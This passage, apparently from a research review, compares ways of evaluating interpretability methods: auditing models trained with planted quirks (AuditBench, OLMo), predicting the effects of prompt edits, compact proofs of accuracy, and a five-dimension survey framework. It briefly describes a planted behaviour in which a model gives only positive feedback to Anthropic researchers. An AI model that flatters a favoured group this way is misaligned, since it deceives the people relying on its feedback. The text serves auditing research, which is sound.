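One method mixed the quirk into the data for a stage of OLMo's original training, which is closer to how a quirk would arise naturally. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than models that learned the quirk afterwards. Models that learned it by imitating another model's answers were generally far harder still. No other ranking of training methods held across quirks, model families and the four interpretability tools compared. A good result on one set of planted behaviours may therefore depend heavily on the method used to plant them.

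The same objection applies to the prompting tools. One AuditBench behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Asking the model to write users' messages exposed this behaviour because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, apparently copying its training conversations. With a natural bias, there might be no such conversations to copy.

Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which fail on simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed in harder real audits. This is plausible when planting only makes a behaviour easier to find. The argument is weaker when planting encodes the behaviour differently, as with the small gradients in InterpBench, because a method could then fail on the planted case but work on a natural one.

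Researchers can test predictions without planting anything. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case Gemma 3 27B explained a function `randomNum(max, min)` and misstated the range of its results in 26 of 30 tries. The parameter names had misled the model, since renaming them `a` and `b` cut the errors to 1 in 30.

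Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change how often a model showed a particular behaviour. A change of at least 50 percentage points counted as an effect, and a change of 15 points or less counted as none. Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve Opus's predictions for either of the two models studied. These tools did not improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

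Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools worked in audits because a planted secret shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. Here the cause is part of the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part matters. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder texts explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Some of these effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do.

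### Proofs built from explanations

All of these tests sample cases. The strictest standard is a mathematical proof about every input, with the explanation as its guide. Gross and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They turn an explanation $E$ into a program $V$ that reads the network's weights $\theta$ and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy on a distribution of inputs:

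$$\Pr\big[\text{the network with weights } \theta \text{ is correct}\big] \;\ge\; V(\theta, E)$$

The networks have one attention layer and return the largest of $K$ numbers. Suppose there are 64 possible numbers and four per input. Running all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. Suppose the explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A proof could then consist of checking, for each of the $64^2 = 4{,}096$ pairs of numbers, how much more attention the larger one gets, and separately checking that the network copies each number correctly.

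If the explanation is wrong, the minimum is low but still holds, because the program checks everything against the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes two resulting measures of an explanation's quality. A more faithful explanation gives a minimum closer to the real accuracy, and a simpler one gives a shorter computation. Researchers need both measures, because checking every input gives a minimum equal to the real accuracy without any explanation.

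The main obstacle to a proof is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation always leaves out small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they all combine in the worst way. Suppose the explained part of a model favours the right answer by a margin of 8, and 16 leftover terms each add 1 or −1 to that margin. If the terms are independent, they typically sum to about 4 in either direction, so the model usually still gets the answer right. A proof has to allow for a sum of −16, so it can't guarantee the answer. Each further layer would add more such terms.

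The method has not gone far beyond toy problems. The 2024 networks had no MLPs or layer normalisation, one part of the proof was hard to shorten, and the proofs gave no new insight into the networks. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. Ladner and Althoff's proven bounds apply to GPT-2, but they only limit how much a replacement for one part of the model can differ from that part near given inputs. This is much weaker than guaranteeing a minimum accuracy for the whole model.

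### The survey's framework

A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues proposes five dimensions for evaluating any interpretability method. They only partly overlap with these demands.

| Dimension | Question | Closest demand |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Intervention evidence |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | A tight bound in a proof |
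| Stability | Do findings survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Reproducibility |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Falsifiability |
| Human interpretability | Do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation? | Prediction |

Under the last dimension, the survey measures an explanation's usefulness on new inputs as

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

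Zhong et al. and Karvonen et al. estimate this quantity with language models in place of people. Prediction depends on more than readability, so placing it under human interpretability is misleading. An explanation with false reasons can be easy to read and still lower the prediction score, as happened in Pando.

The survey also differs from Joshi and colleagues on necessity, which it measures as the share of average performance lost by ablating a part. The three name movers in GPT-2 small would score 0.05, because removing them lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim about a particular input, and making that claim requires specifying whether other heads may take over.

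Barez and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour and success criteria first, choosing baselines, repeating the analysis with different seeds and settings, and reporting all five dimensions along with the failures. They suggest random directions, single neurons, principal components and supervised probes as baselines. They leave out prompting the model, although they criticise other work for omitting behavioural baselines and prompting was the hardest method to beat in AuditBench.

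The protocol also lets researchers set the scope, so the refusal feature might do well on every dimension if the tests contained only chats. Anyone who wants to make a claim about the whole model has to include other kinds of text from the start. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis and need calibrating against experience. Networks with planted circuits could help with this calibration, because researchers can check which scores correspond to finding the right circuit, at least in small models.
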